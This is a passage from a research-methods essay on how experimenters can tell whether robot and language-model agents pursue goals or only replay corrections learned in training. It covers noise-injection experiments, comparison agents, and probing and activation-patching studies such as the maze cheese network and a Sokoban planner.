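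Akam and colleagues expect animals to learn such strategies only after extensive training, because the pattern becomes apparent only over many reversals. This is a serious concern for robots, which may practise with hundreds of thousands of pushes. A robot could learn to recognize several kinds of trouble and react suitably to each, so that it appears to choose its recovery according to the consequences.

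One remedy they suggest is to change where the actions lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task in which A sometimes becomes the usual way to *b* and B the usual way to *a*. The rule "after a reward in *b*, choose B" then stops working, while a planner can learn the new connections and adapt. For a robot, the experimenter could leave the cup in place and change which of two corridors leads to it. Even a perfect planner would need a chance to discover the change before it could adapt.

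### Could the agent have succeeded?

Before an experimenter treats a failure as evidence against goal pursuit, she has to show that the agent was able to succeed in the new state. Witty and colleagues made a useful start by training separate benchmark agents on each altered version of Amidar.

| Change to the game | Benchmark agent's reward, relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
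| New starting position | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| One enemy shifted along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The first four results show that the altered games still offered plenty of reward, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the original agent stood still. The 14% result is odd because removing enemies should make the game easier. It may reflect a problem with training that benchmark agent, and it isn't a useful standard for judging the original agent in that condition.

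A benchmark agent shows that a similar network can learn to act in a state, but not that the original agent had the necessary skills. The original agent may have failed to recognize the altered board, which would be consistent with the unfamiliar activations in its last layer.

Blüml and colleagues tested several types of agent on about 30 easier variations of 17 Atari games, and every type did worse overall than on the original games. The smallest drop was 20%, for agents that receive a list of objects instead of raw pixels. In a study with 128 people, players practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played both the original and a variation. They adapted far better than the agents. This is good evidence that the variations weren't too hard in general, but people have a lifetime of experience with moving objects that an Atari agent lacks.

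Another option is to change the layout while keeping the difficulty the same. Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed their grids, and swapped the start and the goal. These changes kept the shortest path the same length, so a longer route could not have explained a drop in the language model's performance. They found no significant change in performance.

The most direct check is to test the agent's skills one at a time, as suggested earlier for the moved goal on the grid. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a systematic way to do this for navigation agents, which tests perception, memory, planning and decision-making separately and attributes each failed run to one of them. If the experimenter moves the cup and the robot never detects it, the failure is weak evidence about the robot's goals. The failure is much stronger evidence against goal pursuit if the robot detects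 the cup and can reach it but still goes elsewhere.

These skill tests can underestimate an agent. A score above 1 on the goal-directedness scale of Everitt and colleagues means that the experimenter has misjudged the agent's skills and should repeat the tests before interpreting any failures.

Extra training can show what an agent is able to learn, but not what it could do before that training. The XLand agent initially failed at a task in which it had to lead another player to a particular floor, but it succeeded consistently after about 30 minutes of further training on it. An experimenter who uses this method should train a copy and keep the original for the goal tests, because the training may add the corrections she wants to rule out.

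The XLand agent also failed when a chasm separated it from an object it was supposed to approach. It fell in and couldn't get out. The training worlds had never contained an inescapable pit, so the agent had no chance to learn that it could get trapped. If it fell in because it was heading straight for the object, its first actions are evidence of goal pursuit even though its final score was zero, and the failure suggests that it didn't know about chasms.

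## Which comparison agents and training runs does the experiment need?

How much we can learn about a finished agent by perturbing it depends on how it was trained. In the grid example, the copier fails a test that it would have passed if its training had included a single demonstration of overshooting the goal and walking back. An experimenter who receives a finished robot has to guess what its training included. If she trains the agents herself, she can change one detail of the training at a time and see whether recovery changes.

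### Training with and without noise

The simplest comparison uses two groups of agents with the same task, network, starting positions and number of training steps. For one group, software adds noise to the demonstrator's commands. The experimenter then pushes the agents in both groups. Only the group trained with noise should recover if recovery consists of trained corrections, but both should recover if the agents pursue the goal.

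A difference between the groups shows that noise matters, but not what the agents learned from it. The noisy data contain images of the displaced hand as well as corrections, and an agent that pursues the cup may need those images to locate its hand. Success in both groups is also ambiguous, because the clean demonstrations may contain the demonstrator's own small wobbles and corrections.

A third group can show whether the corrections matter or only the variety of states. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) compared two kinds of noise that spread the demonstrations over the same states. System noise disturbs the movement but leaves the recorded command intact, as in DART. Policy noise changes the command itself, so the data contain the wrong one. In one task, a point had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. After 10 demonstrations, agents tested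 under equally strong noise succeeded in 98.0% of runs if trained with system noise and 78.7% if trained with policy noise. With 1,000 demonstrations the gap shrank, with success rates of 98.0% and 92.3%, probably because the errors in the commands averaged out. Familiarity with displaced states was not enough when data were scarce. This result doesn't separate the two explanations, since bad commands would also hamper an agent that was learning to pursue a goal.

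The groups must also share any setting that makes the network respond similarly to nearby states. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalizing a policy for sharp changes in its response between nearby states helped it combine parts of different recorded runs into a path back to familiar states. If only one group trained with such a penalty, it might recover better for reasons unrelated to noise.

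### Disturbed states without injected noise

Training data can include disturbed states even without injected noise. Huang and colleagues' data, for instance, include failed attempts and undirected play. Their method gives a reward of 1 to expert actions and 0 to all others, so the policy learns to return to states where the expert data apply.

Exploration supplies disturbed states as well. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, trained simulated robot arms with single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning. The agent receives one observation of the desired outcome, such as a peg in a hole, and no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. From its own runs, it learns a score for how strongly an action a in state s tends to lead to a future state f:

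score = φ(s, a) · ψ(f)

Here φ and ψ are lists of numbers that the network computes, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal.

Late in training, the agents could pick up a peg they had dropped. Liu and colleagues also displaced the peg, or the lid in a box-covering task, by up to 5 cm along each of three axes. The agents coped well with displacements at the start of an episode and less well with those partway through. Training had included no injected disturbances or demonstrated recoveries. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agents could recover because they had met a wide range of states while exploring. This is plausible, because the agents needed an average of 3,197 episodes to cover the box for the first time and 15,895 to insert the peg. During those episodes, they flipped the lid over,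 pushed it away and knocked the peg against the box.

The direct evidence for this hypothesis is weaker. Agents that practised on goals of mixed difficulty did worse in three of the four displacement tests, but they were also much less successful at the undisturbed tasks.

Wide exploration doesn't rule out goal pursuit either. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) moved agents of this kind closer to the goal in a maze. The agents headed for the nearest region that their network represented as similar to the goal, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. When the researchers gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, agents often detoured through it on the way to the real one. The agents were pursuing places that their network represented as similar to the goal, which is not exactly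 the goal they were given.

An experimenter who wants an unexposed group should log every state that enters training, including those the agent reaches while exploring. She can keep the data close to one path by using a scripted demonstrator. With reinforcement learning, she could end any episode that enters a forbidden region, but this may teach the agent to avoid the region, which would distort the later test.

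The experiment also needs several agents per group, because agents can learn different strategies even when only the random seed differs. Liu and colleagues trained agents to move a block between bins, varying only the seed. One flicked the block over the wall, while another picked it up and dropped it gently.

### Changing the size of the noise

If an agent has only learned corrections in training, the largest disturbance it can recover from should grow with the size of the disturbances it was trained on. Suppose three groups train with pushes of up to 2, 4 and 8 cm, and the experimenter measures each group's limit, the push size at which it recovers half the time. Limits of 3, 6 and 12 cm would fit trained correction. A limit of 15 cm in every group, set by the arm's reach or the camera's view, would fit goal pursuit better.

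Belkhale and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which a simulated arm had to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a peg. They trained agents on 200 scripted demonstrations at each of five levels of system noise, then tested every group at every level. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training noise | Test noise 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 12.0 | 7.3 |
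| 0.1 | 69.7 | 69.0 | 57.3 | 50.3 | 22.7 |
| 0.2 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 82.0 | 74.3 | 50.3 |
| 0.3 | 47.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 38.7 |
| 0.4 | 31.3 | 37.7 | 48.3 | 49.0 | 44.0 |

When test noise rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the agents trained at 0.05 lost 78% of their success, those trained at 0.1 lost 28%, and the groups trained with more noise lost none. Tolerance rose with training noise, as expected if agents learn to correct for noise during training, but success under mild noise fell sharply once training noise exceeded 0.2. Each group should therefore be compared with its own performance under mild disturbance, because otherwise a generally poor agent may be mistaken for a fragile one. The noise here acted at every step, so the result may not carry over to single pushes.

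Belkhale and colleagues attribute the decline to thin coverage. For noise of standard deviation σ in d dimensions, they estimate the probability that a new state lies within a distance ε of at least one of N recorded states as

P = 1 − (1 − erf(ε / 2σ)^d)^N

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. With ε = 1, d = 2 and N = 10, P is about 96% for σ = 1 but only 18% for σ = 4. Restoring 96% would take about 160 recorded states instead of 10. (The formula treats the N distances as independent, although they all start from the same new state, so it overstates coverage somewhat.) Groups with more noise may therefore need more demonstrations, and the experimenter should run the comparison both with equal amounts of data and with roughly equal coverage.

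A recovery limit that stays the same when training noise changes can mislead more easily than one that moves. In the obstacle task, agents trained on 1,000 demonstrations with noise of 0.01 still succeeded in 93.3% of runs at a noise of 0.04, compared with 96.7% for agents trained at 0.04 and 96% for the scripted demonstrator. The tests never reached a noise level at which any group broke down, so these similar rates don't show that recovery is independent of training noise. Even a limit that is in fact fixed can come from a feedback rule. The cart's single number k, learned from pushes of 10 mm, would also work for pushes of a metre if the physics stayed the same.

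A moving limit isn't proof of trained correction, since larger noise may also teach a goal-pursuing agent to recognize more distant positions.

### Withholding one disturbance

The experimenter can also vary the direction of the pushes instead of their size, training the agent with leftward pushes only and testing it with rightward ones. An agent that looks up stored movements has no correction for a rightward push, so it should carry on as if nobody had pushed it. An agent that pursues the cup should turn towards it.

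Many networks trained only on leftward pushes will also correct rightward ones without pursuing a goal. The steering rule u = −kx has the same k on both sides, so a network can learn it from leftward pushes alone. Some networks have a built-in symmetry that turns a mirrored image into a mirrored movement, and some training software flips images at random with the same effect. On a straight path to the cup, a mirrored correction looks the same as goal pursuit.

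The bent path from earlier sections, which runs forward and then right to the cup, solves this. In training, all the pushes during the forward stretch go left. In the test, the experimenter pushes the hand 8 cm to the right halfway along that stretch. A look-up policy should move forward, since its nearest recorded position is on the path. A policy that mirrors its trained correction would move left, back to the path. Only the goal-seeker should move diagonally forward and right.

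An experimenter who trains agents with only leftward pushes and tests them with rightward ones should check the training log for examples of recovery from the right. A demonstrator who overshoots while correcting a leftward push supplies such examples. The experimenter should also train a comparison group with pushes in both directions. If that group can't handle rightward pushes either, the test is too hard to provide evidence about the group trained only with leftward ones.

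Withholding a whole type of disturbance from training avoids the problem of mirror symmetry. Xie and colleagues' work on the Laikago robot comes close to this design, since training with varied latency made the policies more tolerant of latency but not of pushes. The withheld type must still affect the robot in a new way, and a gust of air may not do so if the robot was trained with shoves.

### Crossing noise with goal position

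The experimenter can train four groups of agents to find out whether an agent is heading for the cup or for the cup's usual place, which none of these comparisons shows. The groups cover each combination of noise or no noise in training and a fixed or varied cup position. In the test, she puts the cup somewhere new and pushes the agent's hand on the way.

| Noise in training | Cup in training | If the agent has only trained corrections | If the agent pursues a goal |
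|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fixed | Doesn't recover | Recovers, towards the cup or its usual place |
| Present | Fixed | Returns to the usual path | Recovers, towards the cup or its usual place |
| Absent | Varied | Heads for the cup until the push, then fails | Recovers towards the cup |
| Present | Varied | Recovers if the push and cup position resemble training | Recovers towards the cup, even from unfamiliar combinations |

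The most informative group is trained without noise but with a varied cup position. It had a reason to learn where the cup is but was not deliberately given practice at recovering. If it recovers nearly as well as the group trained with both noise and a varied cup position, practice with disturbances can't be the main cause of its recovery.

Demonstrations of reaching for cups in many positions also take the hand to many places, so a push to the right may put the hand where it would have been on its way to a different cup. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the combination of hand position and cup position is new, since each may be familiar separately. An agent following a short rule such as "move towards the cup in the image" would also pass the test, so she should repeat it with the direct route blocked.

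Comparing recovery percentages can make noise and cup placement seem to interact when they don't. Suppose noise raises recovery from 10% to 90% when the cup is fixed, but only from 85% to 95% when it varies. The gain is eight times as large with the fixed cup, but with the varied cup recovery could rise by at most 15 points. A harder push would bring all four groups away from the extremes. The cup also has to move often enough during training, or the varied groups may still learn to seek its usual place, as agents did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

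### Agents whose answer is known

The experimenter can try the tests on agents whose workings she knows before she tests a network whose goals are in doubt. A nearest-neighbour table, like the one that matched a diffusion policy at grasping cups, is a good negative case. She builds one from each group's training data and runs it through every test. If the table passes a test, passing that test isn't evidence of goal pursuit in agents trained on the same data. A table can't extend a correction from one side to the other, so she should also include a simple feedback rule fitted to the same data.

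For the positive case, she needs an agent that chooses actions by their predicted outcomes. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, built one for robot manipulation. SAILOR starts with an ordinary diffusion policy and searches for improvements to its plan while the robot is acting:

1. The diffusion policy proposes the next eight actions.
2. The software generates 256 random corrections to this plan.
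3. A learned world model predicts where each corrected plan would lead.
4. A reward model and a critic score the predicted states.
5. The software shifts its random corrections towards the best ones and repeats the search, for six rounds in all.
6. The robot executes the first action of the resulting plan, observes the scene and starts again.

The score of a plan with k actions is

Σₕ γʰ R(zₜ₊ₕ) + γᵏ V(zₜ₊ₖ)

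The sum runs from h = 0 to k − 1. z is the world model's compressed description of a state, R is the reward model, and V is the critic's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. γ is set to 0.997, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The reward model learns to give high scores to states from the demonstrations and low scores to states from the robot's own runs.

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, with three training runs per task and 50 trials per run. It outperformed diffusion policies trained on the same demonstrations at every dataset size. On three tasks, it also outperformed diffusion policies given up to 200 demonstrations, roughly five to ten times as many as SAILOR had. But SAILOR had the advantage of training for 100,000 to 500,000 steps in the simulator, while the diffusion policies learned only from demonstrations. Another method also trained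 in the simulator but changed the policy directly, without a world model. It did not match SAILOR even with five times as much simulator training.

To examine recovery more directly, they also let the diffusion policy run until it failed, went back to a point where failure was still avoidable, and let SAILOR take over. SAILOR completed the task in the examples they show. These examples illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it works.

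SAILOR is a complicated positive case because its reward model scores how much a state resembles the demonstrations. If pushed while following the bent path, SAILOR might well return to that path instead of going straight to the cup. To calibrate that test, the experimenter should replace the reward model with one that scores only whether the hand is on the cup, and train a matching critic.

SAILOR's training also included disturbances, because the software added random noise to its actions during data collection. Jain and colleagues call this noise small, but they give its variance as 1, on a scale where commands run from −1 to 1. Every tenth round, the diffusion policy also trained on the corrections that the search had found. With the search switched off, this policy may therefore still recover from disturbances by using what it learned from those corrections. It is a useful comparison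 agent because it has the same training history as the full system but no longer looks ahead.

Calibration replaces the invented probabilities in the earlier calculations with measured ones. The sample size for these measurements is the number of separately trained agents, not the number of trials. If none of 10 negative agents passes a test, the true pass rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. With 30 agents, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

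### A compact protocol

No published study appears to use the full design. Belkhale and colleagues come closest by crossing training noise with test noise, but they don't cross noise with goal position, withhold a direction or compare their agents with a planner.

1. Choose a task with a bent path, and write down what each explanation predicts for every test.
2. Train the four groups that cross noise with goal position, with several random seeds each. Log every state that enters training.
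3. Train further groups with at least three sizes of noise, and one with a direction withheld.
4. Build a nearest-neighbour table and a feedback rule from each dataset, and set up a planner with a known goal.
5. Run the known agents first. Drop any test that the negative cases pass or the planner fails.
6. Test the trained agents with the remaining perturbations, and check separately that they can see the goal and make the necessary movements.
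7. Score the first actions after each push, and treat each trained agent as one observation.

### When the training data are not public

Many robot policies are released without their training data. The experimenter can ask the developer for a summary of the disturbances, goal positions and types of correction in that data. She can also fine-tune copies of the policy on a new task, adding noise for only some of them. If only the copies trained with noise recover, the original training evidently didn't supply the necessary corrections. If the copies trained without noise also recover, they may be using corrections learned from the original data, which she can't check.

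Otherwise, she has to include her uncertainty in the calculation. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the probability of recovering from a new push is 0.8 under goal pursuit and 0.1 under the other explanation, and that the probability of recovering from a familiar push is 0.95 under both. If she thinks there is an even chance that training included the push, the averages are 0.875 and 0.525, so a recovery favours goal pursuit by only about 1.7 to 1.

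## Can evidence from inside the network settle the question?

Only pursuit of a represented goal requires an internal variable that encodes the outcome sought. If researchers can find such a variable and show that changing it sends the agent somewhere else, they depend less on guessing what the training data contained. The two main techniques are probing, which reads a variable from a network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce while it runs), and activation patching, which replaces some of those numbers to see whether behaviour changes.

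### Reading a variable and changing it

To probe a robot policy for the position of a cup, an experimenter runs it in many scenes and records the activations and the cup's position in each. She then trains a small second model, the probe, to predict the position from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which computes a score for each possible answer k:

score for k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of learned weights. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Since the camera image already shows the cup, a powerful probe might locate it without relying much on the policy's processing. The usual control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input and see how much worse it does.

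Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present. Suppose a network steers the cart from the earlier example by the rule u = −0.7x, where x is the sideways offset. Because it processes the whole image, it also has a unit that holds the position c of a target further along. Its output is

u = −0.7x + 0·c

A probe can read the target's position from that unit, but the cart steers the same way wherever the target is.

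Patching tests whether a unit affects the network's steering. The experimenter records the unit's value in a scene with the target on the right, then overwrites the unit with that value in a scene with the target on the left. If the steering doesn't change, the unit plays no part in it, at least in that scene. Patching needs a control, because a large enough change to almost any part of a network will alter its behaviour. A random edit of the same size shows how much of the effect comes from disruption alone.

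*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a gap of this kind in a real network. A probe on the network's activations predicted how decisively an agent would choose its action, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual values. Adding a direction associated with a particular action to the same activations produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the probe measured how decisive the agent was, while the edits were meant to change which action it chose.

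### Redirecting a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner, another case of goal misgeneralization. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork predicted with 82% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, so the choice depended on the layout.

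About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers picked out eleven channels that were active where the cheese was and replaced their activations with ones from other mazes. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%. The second figure would be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they must carry something else too.

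A much smaller edit also worked. When Mini and colleagues set one of 32,768 activations to a large positive value, the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This is close to the retargetability that Flint describes, in which a tiny change gives a system a new target. It is better evidence of a represented goal than recovery from a push, especially because many of the new targets lay outside the region where the cheese had been in training.

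The edits only partly controlled where the agent went. To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the typical probability (the geometric mean) of each correct step along the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. The edits improved the agent's chances of reaching squares at every distance from its usual route to the corner, but success was less likely for distant squares, which are often the most informative targets for a test of recovery.

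### Editing a plan without changing the goal

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model for predicting the consequences of its moves. The agent's network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the 8-by-8 board. Linear probes used these activations to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe had only 160 weights, and the probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. Together, the predictions from the activations usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

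To find out whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, along with the rates for edits of similar size from untrained probes.

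| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, untrained probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, untrained probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes succeeded surprisingly often, which shows why the control matters. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

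These results are strong evidence that the agent acts on an internal plan. But the edits changed only the agent's route and not its goal, since it still pushed the boxes onto the same targets. The results don't show whether the agent has an internal variable for its goal that someone could edit.

Bush and colleagues also disturbed the agent while reading its plan. In five examples, they added a wall across the planned route after the level had started, and each time the decoded plan changed to go around it. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five examples. They chose these examples as illustrations, so the counts aren't success rates. Still, the detours are hard to explain as a return to a familiar path, because the new wall blocked the original route.

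### A map that is easier to read than to edit

Arghal and colleagues got a less clear-cut result from GPT-OSS-20B, the language-model agent they tested in grid worlds. They trained probes to predict what each cell of the grid contained, such as the agent, the goal or a wall. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural-network probe classified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. Even on 15-by-15 grids, the predicted positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones.

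Another probe predicted the agent's next moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the grid and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3% of cases, though guessing would achieve only 0.1%.

Arghal and colleagues then checked the agent's mistakes against its decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on that map. They interpret this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate map and not from the lack of a goal. But the reverse comparison weakens their argument, because between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, depending on the grid's size. The decoded map may therefore be a blurred version of the information the agent uses.

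For the patching test, the researchers used pairs of small grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and in the best move. They copied activations from one run into the other one layer at a time, at three different layers. None of the 456 runs produced a different action. Copying all layers at once did change the action. In 144 control runs, where both grids had the same best move, patching left the action unchanged.

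The success with all layers is less informative than it sounds, because replacing every layer's activations for the text that describes the grid in effect gives the model the other grid. The single-layer failures suggest that the information is spread over several layers. Arghal and colleagues leave open how it causes the agent's actions.

### Editing the goal while the agent recovers

None of these experiments changes a goal while the agent is recovering from a disturbance. The bent-path robot, whose demonstrations go 20 cm forward and then right to a cup, shows how such an experiment could work:

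1. Train the robot with the cup in several places near the end of the path, so that it has a reason to encode the cup's position. Include sideways pushes of up to 4 cm, with corrections that lead back to the path.
2. Find the activations that encode the cup's position, and check in undisturbed runs that editing them sends the hand elsewhere.
3. Push the hand 8 cm to the right, halfway along the forward stretch. This puts it outside the trained range.
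4. Once the robot has observed its new position, set the variable to a point 20 cm to the right of the start. Leave the real cup where it is.
5. Repeat the test with other pushes, other targets and random edits of the same size.

The explanations predict different first movements after the push.

| Edit | Trained corrections | Goal pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left, to the path | Forward and right, to the cup |
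| Variable set to the new point | Left, to the path | Backwards and right, to the new point |
| Random edit of the same size | Left, to the path | Forward and right, to the cup |

A policy might also store a separate set of corrections for each cup position in its training, and the edit might switch it from one set to another. The experimenter should therefore test combinations of hand position and encoded target that did not occur in training. A policy that only selects among stored corrections should become unreliable in these cases, while one that pursues the encoded target should move the hand toward it from most positions within reach.

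If the hand heads for the new target from many unfamiliar states, the variable fits the definition of a represented goal, even if the policy only follows the rule "move towards the encoded position".

How long the edit lasts also matters. A policy that reads the cup's position from each new image will overwrite the variable, so the experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step. If the policy has a memory, she can also make the edit just once. If the hand then keeps moving towards the new point, the agent was storing its target. If it swings back to the cup, the agent was probably reading its target from the image.

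A limited search found no published study that clearly combines an unfamiliar disturbance, an edit to the agent's goal while it recovers, and a check of where it then goes. Perhaps the closest work on robots is *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026), which probes and edits the goal of OpenVLA on a set of LIBERO tasks. The paper identifies the robot's goal by which of those tasks the robot completes, so a successful edit may only switch the robot from one familiar task to another.

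In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, another partial precedent, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) studied a language model writing code for several subtasks in order. They identified "goal heads", network components that carry information about the next subtask. By changing what these heads read partway through one subtask, they could make the model start on another. But they note that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet an unexpected obstacle, so there would be little recovery to study.

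### Does the edit change the goal or the view?

An edit that redirects an agent may change only what the agent perceives. Mini and colleagues found evidence of this in the maze network. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, often in exactly the same way as hiding the cheese from view. Setting one activation to a large value may be like showing the network cheese in another place.

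In that case, the edit is an internal version of moving the goal in the environment. It can still rule out corrections that ignore the cup, and it avoids the unfamiliar image that moving the cup produces. But it can't show that the network represents what it is seeking separately from what it sees.

To separate them, the experimenter needs a behaviour that depends on seeing the cup but not on seeking it. For example, she could choose a new target on the far side of the real cup. If the robot steers around the cup to get there, it still perceives the cup but is no longer trying to reach it. If it knocks the cup over, the edit may have stopped it from perceiving the cup.

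The top-right corner of the maze contains no object for the network to detect. Mini and colleagues measured how the network's activations differed between each maze and a version with an open path further into the top right, then added that difference to the network's activations. This drew the agent towards the corner, and they suggest that the edit raised the corner's priority. It might also have made the network register an open path that wasn't there. Subtracting the same difference did not make the agent avoid the corner, so the edit doesn't simply raise or lower how strongly the agent seeks it.

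### When no goal variable turns up

A failed search is weak evidence that an agent has no goal, because a test can miss components that matter. When Sen Sharma and colleagues stopped 122 goal heads from reading the task, the model still performed about as well. It also largely kept its performance when they blocked about 93% of the heads in the later layers from reading the next subtask and left only those 122 with access. The 122 heads could do the job, but others could replace them, and performance fell sharply only when the researchers blocked 250.

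The type of probe matters too. Linear probes alone would have recovered a much poorer map from the grid-world agent than the small neural-network probe did. An agent whose target never moved in training may not have a variable for it, because the target can be built into the network's fixed weights. The place-seeker on the grid could work this way, reliably returning to (20, 0) without any separate record of that location in its activations for an experimenter to edit.

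As with the moved goal on the grid, one failed edit is weak evidence if the edit would often fail to redirect even an agent that pursues a goal. A failure is much stronger evidence if the same edit reliably redirects the hand in undisturbed runs but not after the push. The push may have disrupted the variable, so the experimenter should then use a probe to check that it still encodes the cup's position. If it does, and the hand returns to the path whatever value she gives the variable, trained correction is the better explanation of that recovery, even though the agent uses a goal variable in familiar states.

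## Does the same problem arise with language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by searching files, running commands or clicking on a screen. Suppose a user asks one to find a contract, and its search tool times out. The agent tries the tool again, gives up on it, and opens the folders one by one until it finds the contract. As with a robot, this recovery has two possible explanations. The agent may be pursuing the goal of finding the contract, or it may be repeating a response it learned in training, which may have included thousands of timeouts followed by second attempts.

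Covariate shift affects language models too. A model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If it was trained only on correct solutions, then after a mistake it has to continue from text unlike any in its training data. Developers can add training texts in which a correction follows a mistake, or generate examples of agents repairing errors. Reinforcement learning can also reward attempts in which the model happened to correct itself.

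### Mistakes inserted into mathematics problems

The closest counterpart to noise injection is in *Physics of Language Models*, where Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on school-level mathematics problems generated by a program. Each solution calculates one quantity at a time, and the usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity that depends on others not yet known.

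Before each step of a solution, the software inserted such a mistake with probability p, followed by a marker that means "go back". After each mistake, it inserted another with the same probability, so the average number of mistakes per correct step was p/(1 − p), or one when p was 0.5. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so a higher p meant fewer problems in the training text.

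In one set of experiments, the models trained on problems with up to 15 operations. Inserting mistakes into the training data with p = 0.5 raised their accuracy on problems with 23 operations from 78% to 94%. The models rarely reproduced such mistakes. With p = 0.2, they used the marker less than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

DART keeps the noise out of the labels, but these models trained on the mistakes as well as the corrections. Excluding the mistakes from the training objective made little difference to accuracy. The type of mistake mattered more. In a version that was easier to produce, the software took a later step from the same solution and presented it as the mistake, although it was sometimes a good next step. This raised average accuracy across all the tests from 91.8% to 95.5% at p = 0.1, but lowered it to 74.6%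 at p = 0.5.

Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Even in models trained on data without mistakes, a lightly trained probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, though it caught only about 60% of the models' own first mistakes. When Ye and colleagues used the probe to send a model back for another random attempt, accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose only from 78% to 80%. The models trained on corrections had therefore learned a skill that retrying could not replace.

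That skill doesn't require a represented goal. A model could learn "if this quantity isn't ready, write the marker and choose another" without any variable for the answer it is looking for. On the standard tests, the models computed almost no quantities that the question didn't require, so the question guided their choice of steps. But models trained on data without mistakes did this too, so it isn't evidence that practice with corrections produced goal pursuit.

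### The same error from another source

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model's response to an error depends on who appears to have made it. In one condition, the user's message contains a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the same wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

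1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 20% when the error is its own, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering.

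Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. In five common datasets used to teach models to follow instructions, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. In two datasets of text generated by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Reinforcement learning can produce such text without anyone writing example corrections. If the model is rewarded only for its final answer, an attempt that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer earns full reward, and training makes the whole attempt more likely.

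To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 5,306 reasoning examples, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, but the improvement carried over to mathematics problems. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across the 14 models.

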